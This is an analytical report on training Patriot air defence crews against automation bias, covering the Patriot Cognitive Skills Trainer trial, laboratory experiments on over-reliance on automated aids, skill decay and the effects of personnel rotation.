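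Hawley and Mares do not report a trial of the programme, and Hawley and colleagues were not optimistic that the Army would adopt it. They named training time, training quality and soldiers' motivation as obstacles, and expected adaptive crews to remain the exception unless the Army removed those obstacles.

### How an expert might judge one doubtful track

Klein's model of recognition-primed decision-making explains why the programme emphasises varied practice so strongly. In this model, an expert recognises a pattern in the cues and recalls an action script, a course of action that suited similar cases before. The expert then tests the script against a mental model and tries another if the first would not work this time.

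Suppose Patriot's software labels a track as an anti-radiation missile. The track is 30 kilometres away, flying towards the battery at 250 metres a second, and has not answered an IFF query.

An experienced tactical control officer looks for further cues. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so a launch may appear as one track splitting into two. This track has been on the screen for several minutes and did not split from another track. Friendly aircraft have been coming home along the same route all night. The officer recognises the pattern of a returning aircraft with a broken IFF set. The script for that pattern is to hold fire, ask the battalion about friendly flights and keep watching the track.

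The officer now imagines what would happen if this guess were wrong. After 30 seconds of waiting, the track would be 22.5 kilometres away. If launching took nine seconds, it would come another 2.25 kilometres closer, to 20.25. According to Graves and colleagues, the older type of Patriot missile has a top speed of about 1.56 kilometres a second. The interceptor and the track would therefore meet after about

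20.25 / (1.56 + 0.25) ≈ 11 seconds,

roughly 17 kilometres from the battery. The crew can afford to wait. At one kilometre a second, the track would reach the battery in 30 seconds, so the same script would be fatal and the officer would have to reject it.

The example is invented, and the calculation assumes that the interceptor reaches its top speed instantly and the track does not accelerate. No officer would do this arithmetic at the console. According to the model, experts know from practice roughly how long they can wait.

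A novice may see the same screen and recognise only the pattern from drill, in which the crew should fire when a missile symbol is heading for the battery. In 2003 the software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, so the missing reply could not confirm the label, though a novice may think it does. A crew needs a fairly detailed understanding of the software to see this.

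### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues built the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer because they had seen crews make few real decisions during certification exercises. They wanted to present, in a few hours, problems that a soldier might otherwise take years to encounter. The trainer runs on an ordinary computer and contains no classified information. It is set in a fictional war in the southeastern United States, where a Patriot battery protects an assembly area for American ground forces.

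To find suitable problems, the researchers asked 26 experts at the air defence school which situations force a crew to think. Their answers produced nine types:

- judging how a fault affects the battery's mission;
- setting priorities for reloading and repairs;
- reacting to the launch of an anti-radiation missile;
- carrying out an order to engage a track, for example when friendly and enemy tracks merge;
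- clarifying a track that the system has classified wrongly;
- engaging a cruise missile;
- engaging a mass of threatening aircraft;
- countering a swarm or a coordinated attack on the air defences;
- engaging several types of ballistic missile mixed with other threats.

In each problem, the user sees a series of still pictures of the radar screen, followed by a page of data that a real crew would have to collect from several places. The page sorts the data under headings from a standard Army checklist: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops and equipment, and time. The user chooses or ranks possible actions and marks the facts that mattered most, without operating any switches.

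The trainer has five modules: one beginner, one intermediate and three advanced. In the beginner module, the user gets an expert's explanation after each decision. The advanced modules contain more decisions and less help. If a user's answers differ greatly from the experts', the user sees the battle go catastrophically wrong and can then reconsider.

The trainer provides only part of the training that Hawley and Mares had proposed. Its problems are varied and its feedback is quick, but people work through the problems alone or in informal pairs, not as crews. It also has no time limit, because the researchers cared more about the quality of decisions than their speed. Working through a checklist without time pressure is more deliberate than the fast recognition in Klein's model. It could still help novices learn which cues to look for, but it does not give them practice in finding those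 cues within a minute.

### Scoring answers against the experts

Many of these problems have no certain answer, so the trainer measures how close a user's answers come to those of four experts: the manager of the Top Gun course, an instructor on the warrant officers' basic course, a recent graduate of that course, and a sergeant who taught on the Master Gunner course. The experts discussed each problem until they agreed on an answer.

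When users rank their top three actions from a list, the trainer gives every unranked action a 4. It then subtracts the experts' rank from the user's rank for each action, squares the difference and adds up the results. Graves and colleagues give this example with five possible actions:

| Action | Experts' rank | User's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | (3 − 1)² = 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
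| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 1 | (1 − 3)² = 4 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

A perfect match scores 0, and the worst possible score here is 26. This user scored 8, which is 31 percent of the maximum. The trainer labels scores up to 19 percent "similar" to the experts, 20 to 49 percent "related" and 50 percent or more "dissimilar", so this answer is "related".

Another user in the same example agrees with the experts on the first two actions but puts D third, an action the experts did not choose. That answer scores only 2, or 8 percent, and counts as "similar". The first user was rated lower than this one, despite picking the same three actions as the experts in a different order.

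This is reasonable if the order matters most, as it may in a heavy raid. But the score doesn't reflect how much harm an action would do, so the user would still be rated "similar" if D meant firing at a friendly aircraft. The Army's 2008 score sheet for air battles was cruder, but a crew failed if it engaged a friendly aircraft.

### The trial at Fort Bragg

The same 20 soldiers who had described their past training in the institute's survey tried the trainer in a classroom at Fort Bragg. Sixteen were enlisted operators and four were warrant officers. The trial included no commissioned officers, although new tactical control officers were half of the intended audience. The soldiers spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on the five modules.

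| Module | Mean score | Lowest and highest | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners' | 76% | 38% and 100% | 34 minutes |
| Intermediate | 64% | 29% and 100% | 36 minutes |
| Advanced 1 | 53% | 22% and 78% | 23 minutes |
| Advanced 2 | 42% | 0% and 79% | 28 minutes |
| Advanced 3 | 48% | 0% and 93% | 12 minutes |

These percentages appear to be the share of points a soldier earned by matching the experts, not the squared distances. The falling scores suggest the later modules were harder. They do not show whether anyone learned, because no soldier took two equally difficult modules, one before practice and one after. A soldier could have improved considerably and still scored lower on a harder module with less help.

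One of the beginners' problems showed a ballistic missile track with an anomaly, and soldiers could choose more than one action. Fourteen chose to put a hold on engaging it, 14 chose to report the anomaly, and only one set the track for automatic engagement. When a track of unknown identity appeared, 18 asked the battalion to verify it and two declared it hostile. Most of these soldiers were already cautious about doubtful tracks, at least in a quiet classroom with as much time as they wanted. They had much more trouble deciding which threat to deal with first when several arrived together.

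### What the soldiers thought they had learned

After the training, the soldiers rated their skill in 11 areas, as it had been before and as it was now, on a scale from 0 to 7. Eighteen sets of ratings were usable. The average rose in all 11 areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six:

- setting priorities for work and tasks (3.94 to 4.89);
- reviewing and changing priorities (3.94 to 4.67);
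- setting priorities among tracks or targets (4.28 to 5.06);
- anticipating that one track would split into several (4.72 to 5.22);
- anticipating the launch of air-to-surface or anti-radiation missiles (4.78 to 5.33);
- anticipating the intent of a track or hostile formation (4.44 to 5.22).

Countering a wrongly classified track, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, was not among the six. The trainer may still have taught it, since the average rose from 3.72 to 4.33, a bigger gain than for two of the six, and only just missed the usual threshold for significance. With 18 people, whether a gain of this size is significant depends a good deal on how much their answers vary.

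The six successes are fragile for a related reason. By convention, a result is significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5 percent of the time when nothing had really changed. Testing 11 areas gives chance 11 opportunities. A strict correction lowers the threshold to

0.05 / 11 ≈ 0.0045,

and the best result in the trial was 0.009, so none of the six would pass. This correction is probably too severe here, because the areas overlap and all the averages rose. The ratings are decent evidence that soldiers felt somewhat more capable overall, but weak evidence about which skills had improved.

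The form may also have encouraged them to report progress. Soldiers marked "before" and "after" on the same scale, in the same sitting, once the training was over. Someone who has just spent two hours on a course may well put the second mark higher out of politeness. There is still a case for collecting both ratings afterwards, since people often overrate a skill until they find out how hard it is.

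### What the trial leaves open

The study had no comparison group. If another 20 soldiers had spent the same two hours discussing air battles with a good warrant officer, their ratings might have risen just as much. The researchers also did not test the soldiers in a simulator afterwards or track them after they returned to duty. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the training improved decisions in real operations. They chose self-ratings because tracking soldiers and retesting them later would have been much less feasible.

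More fundamentally, the score measures agreement with four experts. Their answers varied from one scenario to the next, and their individual experience strongly influenced their discussions, so a different panel might have reached a different consensus. Some soldiers disputed the experts' reasoning, and one pointed out that some of his answers differed because his battery had its own procedures. Two were visibly frustrated after giving low priority to a swarm of radar-attacking Harpy drones that the experts considered far more important.

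The experts may well have been right about the drones, but a program that marks down a soldier who has a good reason for disagreeing teaches conformity, which is close to the fault critics found in drill. Graves and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the modules over several sessions and having an instructor discuss the answers. This would also bring the training closer to the coached practice Hawley and Mares want, although its value would then depend heavily on the instructor.

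The soldiers mostly liked the trainer. Eighteen of the 20 found the scenarios realistic, and 15 said they would recommend it to all Patriot crews. Some complained that the enemy's weapons were out of date, a result of keeping the material unclassified.

The institute briefed the air defence school's leaders in October 2016. It gave copies to the school, the instructors of the warrant officers' advanced course, the operators of the SPEAR simulations, the command above them and the brigade at Fort Bragg. There seems to be no public record that any of them made the trainer a regular part of their courses, or that anyone ran a second trial. Units may have used it without publishing anything.

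In 2019 Drzymala, Graves and colleagues were still recommending scenario-based training away from the equipment, this time for whole teams. They also wanted operators to learn early how their crew fits into the wider chain of command, and to practise predicting the indirect effects of their actions. They recommended adding standard measures of supervisory skill to the results evaluators already looked at. Without such measures, the Army would find it hard to tell whether the training worked.

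## Training against automation bias

The Fort Bragg trial could not show whether training changed what soldiers did. Psychologists in other fields have run experiments that can test this. The participants were mostly students or pilots, who supervised a simulated cockpit or life-support system with a computer aid that occasionally gave wrong advice. Training reduced some errors, but no method came close to eliminating them, and training sometimes helped only with the type of failure that people had practised.

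### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the machine failed to report, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. A Patriot crew makes an omission error if it overlooks a missile because the software has labelled it harmless. The crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error by acting on a false label.

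Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, press a button at certain points on a map and react when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

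The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They could have spotted each mistake on the gauges or the map, which they knew were always accurate. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that its directives were right about 82 percent of the time when the actual figure was 94 percent. People can evidently doubt a machine in general and still follow it in a particular case.

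Students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who had to notice everything themselves.

### Telling people about the problem

In a second experiment, Skitka compared ways of preparing people. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and all knew that the aid could be wrong. Some learned only that they could check its directives, while others learned that they had to. A third group also had a lesson about automation bias, which covered both types of error and how to avoid them.

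| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, plus the lesson on automation bias | 2.59 |

Only the lesson made a statistically significant difference. It cut commission errors by about a third, but students who received it still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because a missing announcement, unlike a wrong directive, gives people nothing to check.

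Skitka also displayed the word "Verify" with every directive for half of the students, which had no effect. Adding a second crew member did not help either, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reported in an aviation psychology journal. This is discouraging for Patriot, where the tactical control officer and the assistant are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. But an experienced crew might do better, since the students had practised together for only a few minutes and the co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while they watched.

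Skitka's analysis of this experiment covered only the two types of error, so it does not show whether the lesson also made students ignore more of the correct directives.

### Experiencing failures during training

Students who have only heard that a machine can fail may behave differently from students who have seen one fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

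All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected.

In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent overlooked the fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure what the second had learned in training, but a Patriot crew that learns this way in a war may let a missile through in the process.

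For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of all students started the wrong repair. Those who had experienced misses did no better than the rest. They had learned to keep watching while the alarm was silent, but this did not make them check the aid's diagnosis. According to Bahner and colleagues, an earlier experiment by the Berlin group found that people who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely when the aid was silent.

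The analysis included only 23 students, so the percentages are rough. The 80 and 18 percent correspond to about eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. Still, the difference is large, and it supports Hawley and Mares's warning that crews may learn to handle only the surprises they see in training.

About a fifth of the students who started the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to see that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. They either drew the wrong conclusion from the readings or gave the diagnosis too much weight.

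Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, because every kind of training left many errors. But training that prevents a third of commission errors is still worth having when each error could kill an aircrew.

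### Three crews and 1,000 recommendations

A crew can catch more of a machine's errors either by becoming more suspicious of all its recommendations or by getting better at telling wrong recommendations from sound ones. An experiment that counts only the errors caught may not distinguish between the two.

Suppose that Patriot's software makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. Crew A has ordinary training. It catches 20 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejects 1 percent of the sound ones. Crew B has the same training and an order to doubt the machine. It catches 58 percent of the wrong recommendations but rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. Crew C has learned where the software goes wrong and which data would reveal it. It catches as many errors as Crew B but rejects only as many sound recommendations as Crew A.

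| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught (of 10) | 2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Sound recommendations refused (of 990) | 9.9 | 99 | 9.9 |
| Share of refusals that were justified | 17% | 6% | 37% |

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar, separates these two changes. Imagine that every recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong ones arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The crew refuses a recommendation when its suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between their averages is

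d′ = z(share of wrong ones caught) − z(share of sound ones refused),

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the curve. A larger d′ means that the crew is better at telling the groups apart. For the three crews:

- Crew A: −0.84 − (−2.33) ≈ 1.5
- Crew B: 0.20 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5
- Crew C: 0.20 − (−2.33) ≈ 2.5

So Crew B is no better than Crew A at recognising a wrong recommendation; it just refuses recommendations more readily. It catches 3.8 more errors than Crew A and refuses 89.1 more sound recommendations, or about 23 for each extra error caught. That is a terrible trade if those refusals let missiles through, but it may be a good one if they only delay a shot by a few seconds while someone checks the track's speed. That check could also bring Crew B closer to Crew C.

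Hawley and Mares want crews to avoid both blind faith and wholesale mistrust, and warn commanders not to underestimate how difficult this is.

### Why rare errors get missed

The same figures help explain why people miss rare errors. If a crew followed all 1,000 recommendations without checking them, it would make only 10 mistakes. Crew A makes about 18, counting the sound recommendations it refuses, and even Crew C makes about 14. On an ordinary day, an operator who never questions the software is right more often than one who does. Questioning it is better only if shooting at a friendly aircraft counts as a worse mistake than refusing a sound recommendation, but operators seldom experience the consequences of shooting at a friendly aircraft in routine work.

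When the thing people are looking for seldom appears, they become less willing to report it and miss it more often when it does. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Better software can make this worse. A 2016 review, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

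At some point, errors become so rare that most operators never see one. Slides published by the National Academies give the example of a failure that occurs 0.1 percent of the time, which the typical user never encounters. If each recommendation had a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, an operator who handled 100 of them would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no errors at all:

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90.

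Such operators can learn when to doubt the system only in training.

### Explaining how the machine errs

Crews can be taught where the software goes wrong. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested a modest version of this idea. People searched for underwater mines with an automated aid, and the researchers told some of them how often it raised false alarms. The informed group trusted the aid more. Their willingness to report a mine stayed about the same whether the aid raised few false alarms or many, while the uninformed group's willingness varied with the aid's false alarm rate.

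Knowing the false-alarm rate helps a crew keep a stable threshold for trusting alarms, which makes it less likely to drift towards blind trust or general suspicion. But the crew cannot tell from the rate which alarms are false. A Patriot operator who knows that 5 percent of missile labels are wrong has a better idea of how wary to be, but also needs to know what causes wrong labels in order to judge a particular track. For example, a descending aircraft with a broken IFF can look like an anti-radiation missile.

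Feedback on results doesn't necessarily produce this knowledge. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), researchers told people immediately how well they had performed with an aid whose reliability changed during the session. Trust fell in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. That resembles Crew B's general suspicion more than Crew C's knowledge of the system. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) offers a possible explanation. People may expect automation to be perfect, so a few errors damage their trust disproportionately, and they often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is.

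Training based on failures carries the same risk, so after each exercise trainers would need to explain why the software failed and under what conditions it usually works.

### Cadets, civilians and advice from an AI

In the experiment closest to air defence, participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or younger, whom Horowitz and Kahn had tested in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

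Participants learned to identify aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave their own answer first, then usually received a recommendation from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

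In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, and civilians 9.0 percent. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets switched 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice.

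The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

At first sight, the cadets resemble Crew C, because they followed less wrong advice without refusing more sound advice. Kahn and colleagues counted a refusal of sound advice in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. But those two figures are doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect

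236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

trials, and the analysis includes 516. So it apparently includes trials in which the cadet had already agreed with the AI. Someone who agrees with correct advice has no reason to switch, and the scoring seems to have counted this as refusing the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

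The cadets' results are also hard to attribute to their training. West Point teaches its students about AI, but they were not randomly assigned to attend. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. People who can identify the aircraft themselves need advice less. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

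The design of the aircraft experiment may have made both groups look better than a Patriot crew would, because everyone had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to do this. In a Patriot van, the software's label is already on the screen when the crew starts thinking about a track. A trainer could hide the label for a few tracks in a simulated battle and ask the crew to classify them from speed, route and IFF alone, which would at least give them practice in forming their own opinion.

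Everyone saw the aircraft and had to judge it, so the experiment could not measure omission errors, such as a cadet failing to notice a missile that the software had missed.

### From the laboratory to the van

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned air defence crews to different kinds of training against automation bias and then tested them. Results from students and pilots may partly apply to these crews. Experts show the bias too, so Patriot crews are unlikely to be immune. How much training would reduce their bias, if at all, is much less certain.

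The aid in Skitka's first experiment made 12 mistakes in about an hour, and the one in the Berlin test made three in 100 minutes, whereas a Patriot crew may work shifts for weeks without the system making an error. Bahner and colleagues also trained and tested their students in the same session, so their results cannot show whether the benefit lasts a month.

A more basic difference is that the students could check Skitka's gauges, which were always right. Two Patriot batteries can share the same false track, so comparing them may not reveal the error. Training in cross-checking works only if crews know which sources can be wrong together.

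It is unclear whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites one experiment in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. The effect may vary with the task, so an unhurried experiment could overestimate or underestimate how much a crew with one minute to decide would rely on automation.

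### Querying a classification

According to Hawley, instructors since 2003 have encouraged Patriot trainees to question the software's classification and identification of tracks, and have shown them how to do it. The Army has also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training. Hawley thinks that perhaps the most important change since the war is the acceptance that Patriot is fallible.

The 2003 incidents suggest some steps of a query, though he does not list them himself. A crew could check the track's speed, ask the battalion about friendly flights, and make sure the battery has the right codes loaded before treating a missing IFF reply as suspicious.

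Skitka's results suggest that an order to query everything would achieve little by itself. Showing trainees how to check is more promising, because the effort involved affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. A crew that has drilled until it can find a track's speed in two seconds will probably check more tracks than one that needs ten.

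The Berlin results also suggest that practising incidents like those of 2003 should make crews better at catching aircraft mislabelled as missiles, but perhaps not at catching anything else. This fits Hawley's observation that crews in later software tests still made such mistakes, particularly when unscripted events put them in situations they had not trained for.

### Accountability and wariness in the whole unit

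Commanders may not be able to keep operators alert just by holding them responsible for mistakes. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested accountability with airline pilots on simulated flights in computerised cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. In Skitka's first student experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both types.

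Neither finding proves that a sense of responsibility prevents errors, because conscientious people may both feel responsible and check more. Still, the pilots' results give little support to the idea that the threat of a punishment such as the reprimand recommended for the tactical director in 2003 would make the next crew more careful.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing cues that they would have expected but that were not there. A Patriot crew may likewise sincerely remember checking a track's speed when nobody looked at it. Trainers should therefore use console recordings to determine whether a crew checked a track.

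*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, traces automation bias to the organisation as well as to the user and the design of the machine. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that if an army's procedures require its soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the error comes from the people who wrote the procedures, even if an operator presses the button. By this standard, the Army was responsible for much of the trust that Patriot crews had in their system in 2003.

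Hawley looks for a remedy in what the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous, complicated work in unpredictable conditions with very few disasters. His examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People in these organisations watch closely for small anomalies and try to correct them before they cause accidents, an attitude he calls "intelligent wariness".

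Applying this to Patriot could help because a unit can remember and pass on warnings that one crew would never collect by itself. In a warier organisation, the battery in Jordan that encountered false missile tracks before the invasion would have reported the first one, someone would have investigated it, and every other crew would have heard about it before its next shift. Operators would then have some of the knowledge that distinguishes Crew C without each having to experience the failure.

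The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for specific kinds of training. Researchers chose these organisations because they had succeeded, so it is hard to know whether wariness caused the success. Controllers and deck crews also handle real aircraft every day and see the results at once, while Patriot crews rarely fire.

In 2017 Hawley wrote that Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations, and he did not expect becoming one to be easy. People find it hard to stay wary all the time. Several of the organisations he admires also had to create separate subcultures, which often put them at odds with their parent institutions.

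## Experience, skill decay and personnel rotation

A unit retains its knowledge of past failures only if the people who saw them stay long enough to teach others. Many soldiers in Patriot batteries are new to their jobs, and those who have mastered the work may leave soon afterwards.

### The 5,000-hour estimate

Hawley and Mares thought that 5-7 ADA's gunnery programme allowed too little time. A new soldier had 270 days to pass Table XII. At 40 hours a week, that makes

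270 / 7 × 40 ≈ 1,540 hours,

which is less than a third of Donald Norman's 5,000-hour minimum for an entry-level expert. That figure covers all relevant preparation, so the 20-week school course counts too. It adds about 800 hours and brings the total to 2,340, or 47 percent.

Even this assumes that the soldier spends every working hour on relevant training. Soldiers in a battery also maintain trucks, stand guard and go on leave. If only half of their working time counts, a soldier who leaves school with 800 hours gains 20 hours a week and needs another 210 weeks, or about four years, to reach 5,000. Officers have less time than that, because a tactical control officer is usually a lieutenant, and a lieutenant normally becomes a captain about four years after joining, including time at school.

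Hawley and Mares use "practice" to mean deliberate practice, in which a coach chooses the exercises and corrects the trainee. The psychologist Anders Ericsson made this idea famous, but later research has cast doubt on whether expertise takes a fixed number of hours. In a 2007 study of chess players, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found one who had become a master after about 3,000 hours of practice and another who had needed more than 23,000. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that practice explained about a quarter of the differences between people's performance in games, but only about 1 percent in professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies had not measured deliberate practice. Performance in a job is also harder to score than a game of chess.

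Some soldiers would therefore be ready well before 5,000 hours and others well after, so an army that certified people at 5,000 hours would still be judging them by time served rather than skill. The variation fits better with another of Hawley and Mares's recommendations, that training should last as long as each person needs to reach the standard. Their basic complaint still holds, because 1,540 hours is low even compared with the time the fastest chess player took.

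### Israeli control officers and air traffic controllers

Hawley and Mares also compared Patriot crews with their Israeli counterparts and with U.S. air traffic controllers. Israel required at least 31 months of training, interspersed with service in a unit, before it fully certified a Patriot tactical control officer. A U.S. en route controller, who directs aircraft between airports, spent four months at an academy and then two to three years as an apprentice, a total of 28 to 40 months. At 40 hours a week, 31 months is about 5,400 hours, and 28 to 40 months is about 4,900 to 6,900.

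The Israeli figure is the more useful comparison because it concerns the same weapon and post. A US lieutenant who spent 18 and a half weeks on the basic course and then met the 270-day deadline could hold the Army's highest crew certification after about 13 months. But the two certificates may not be equivalent, because full certification in Israel could be closer to what Hawley and Mares call being qualified, and Israeli officers may do a good deal of supervised duty before they receive it.

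Hawley and Mares give no error rates for any of these groups, so the comparison shows that two other organisations considered this kind of work hard to learn, but not that their longer training led to fewer mistakes. An apprentice controller also directs real aircraft throughout the day with an instructor listening, and so gets more practice per hour than someone in a quiet Patriot van.

The length of a controller's apprenticeship depends on how complex the local airspace is, and a similar rule might suit Patriot. The Army could require more of a crew that will defend a busy air base among allied aircraft than of one with a simpler task. This would be difficult if crews did not know in advance where they were going. In August 2024 a Patriot battery left the Indo-Pacific for the Middle East at short notice, the first ever to make that move, according to the U.S. Army's *B Battery, 1st Battalion,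 1st Air Defense Artillery Regiment returns*. The Army presented the battery's success in an unfamiliar region as proof of readiness, but the crews also had to learn new airspace and new threats quickly.

### How fast skills fade

The introduction to 5-7 ADA's programme calls air battle skills "highly perishable". Research on skill decay, the loss of unused skills, broadly supports this, although findings differ on how fast skills decay.

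In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results on skill loss from 53 articles. The loss was close to zero immediately after training and reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. People lost mental skills faster than physical ones, and lost more on tasks that called for accuracy than on those that called for speed. Judging a doubtful track is a mental task that calls for accuracy, so on this evidence it should be among the first skills to decline.

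A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also linked greater mental demands and longer gaps to greater loss. But the average loss was only 0.38, and for gaps of more than a day it ranged from 0.24 to 0.84.

The difference matters a good deal in practice. Suppose that crews score 85 points on average just after training, that the pass mark is 70, and that the standard deviation is 8. If scores follow a normal curve, the losses would have these effects:

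| Loss in standard deviations | Average score | Crews that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 3% |
| 0.38 (average in the later meta-analysis) | 82 | 7% |
| 0.84 (largest in the later meta-analysis) | 78 | 15% |
| 1.4 (more than a year, 1998) | 74 | 32% |

The scores are invented, and few Patriot crews go a whole year without practice. Still, an army that expected the scores in the second row would worry much less about gaps in training than one that expected those in the last.

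The later meta-analysis found greater loss in closed-loop tasks, which consist of separate steps with a definite end. This also complicates the idea that judgment fades before drill, because setting up a launcher is a closed-loop task and following a developing air battle is not. Each of the two main parts of a Patriot crew's work thus has a feature associated with faster decay, so a battery has to keep practising both to stay ready.

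*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the newest review, is much larger, drawing on 1,344 results from 457 reports. It criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most of which covered short gaps in practice. Longer gaps are hard to study because researchers must find the same people again months or years later. The review covers procedures with a physical component, so it is more useful to the Army for reloading missiles than for deciding whether a missile on the screen is real.

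### Going to work without practising

An operator can work at the console every day and still lose the skill of intervening. Suppose an operator works 100 eight-hour shifts on a deployment and the software makes no mistakes. The operator gains 800 hours of experience and practises reading the display, sending reports and updating orders, but goes several months without having to overrule a classification.

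Another weakness of counting hours is that Norman's total would rise by 800 for the operator even though their ability to catch an error may have declined. The operator may also feel more competent because nothing has gone wrong.

Recent wars have evidently given many air defenders combat experience that the crews of 2003 lacked. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Air Defense Focus Shifts* reported in August 2026 that the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command had shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months of conflict with Iran, although the command also operates other weapons.

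Boredom may be less of a problem for them too. The command's senior warrant officer, Noel Del Real, told Aviation Week that soldiers become highly vigilant and focused once they accept that they are the enemy's first target. That is plausible for a battery under regular attack, though it is a leader's description rather than a measurement.

Combat mostly gives crews practice in shooting down real threats. A crew that has watched the software correctly label hundreds of real missiles should be quick and confident, but may rarely have had to reject a label. This experience could make the crew better at defending a base but no better, or even worse, at sparing friendly aircraft.

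### What rotation does to a crew

Suppose a soldier stays in a battery for 24 months and takes nine of them to pass Table XII. The soldier is then fully certified for at most 15 months, or 63 percent of the stay. If the soldier leaves after 18 months, the share falls to half.

A crew stays together for less time than each member serves in it. Suppose that the three people in the van each stay 24 months and arrived eight months apart, so that one leaves every eight months. Each replacement has already passed Table IV, the individual test, but 5-7 ADA's deadlines allow about six more months before the crew must pass Table XII. If the crew restarts its certification after every change and takes the full six months, it is intact and fully certified for only about two months in every eight.

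That case is pessimistic, because a replacement may have certified with another crew, and a good crew can finish well before the deadline. The battery could also have all three people arrive and leave together. It would then get up to 15 months from a fully certified crew, but would lose everything the three knew at once. Staggered arrivals break up crews more often, but always leave someone in the van who remembers the last deployment.

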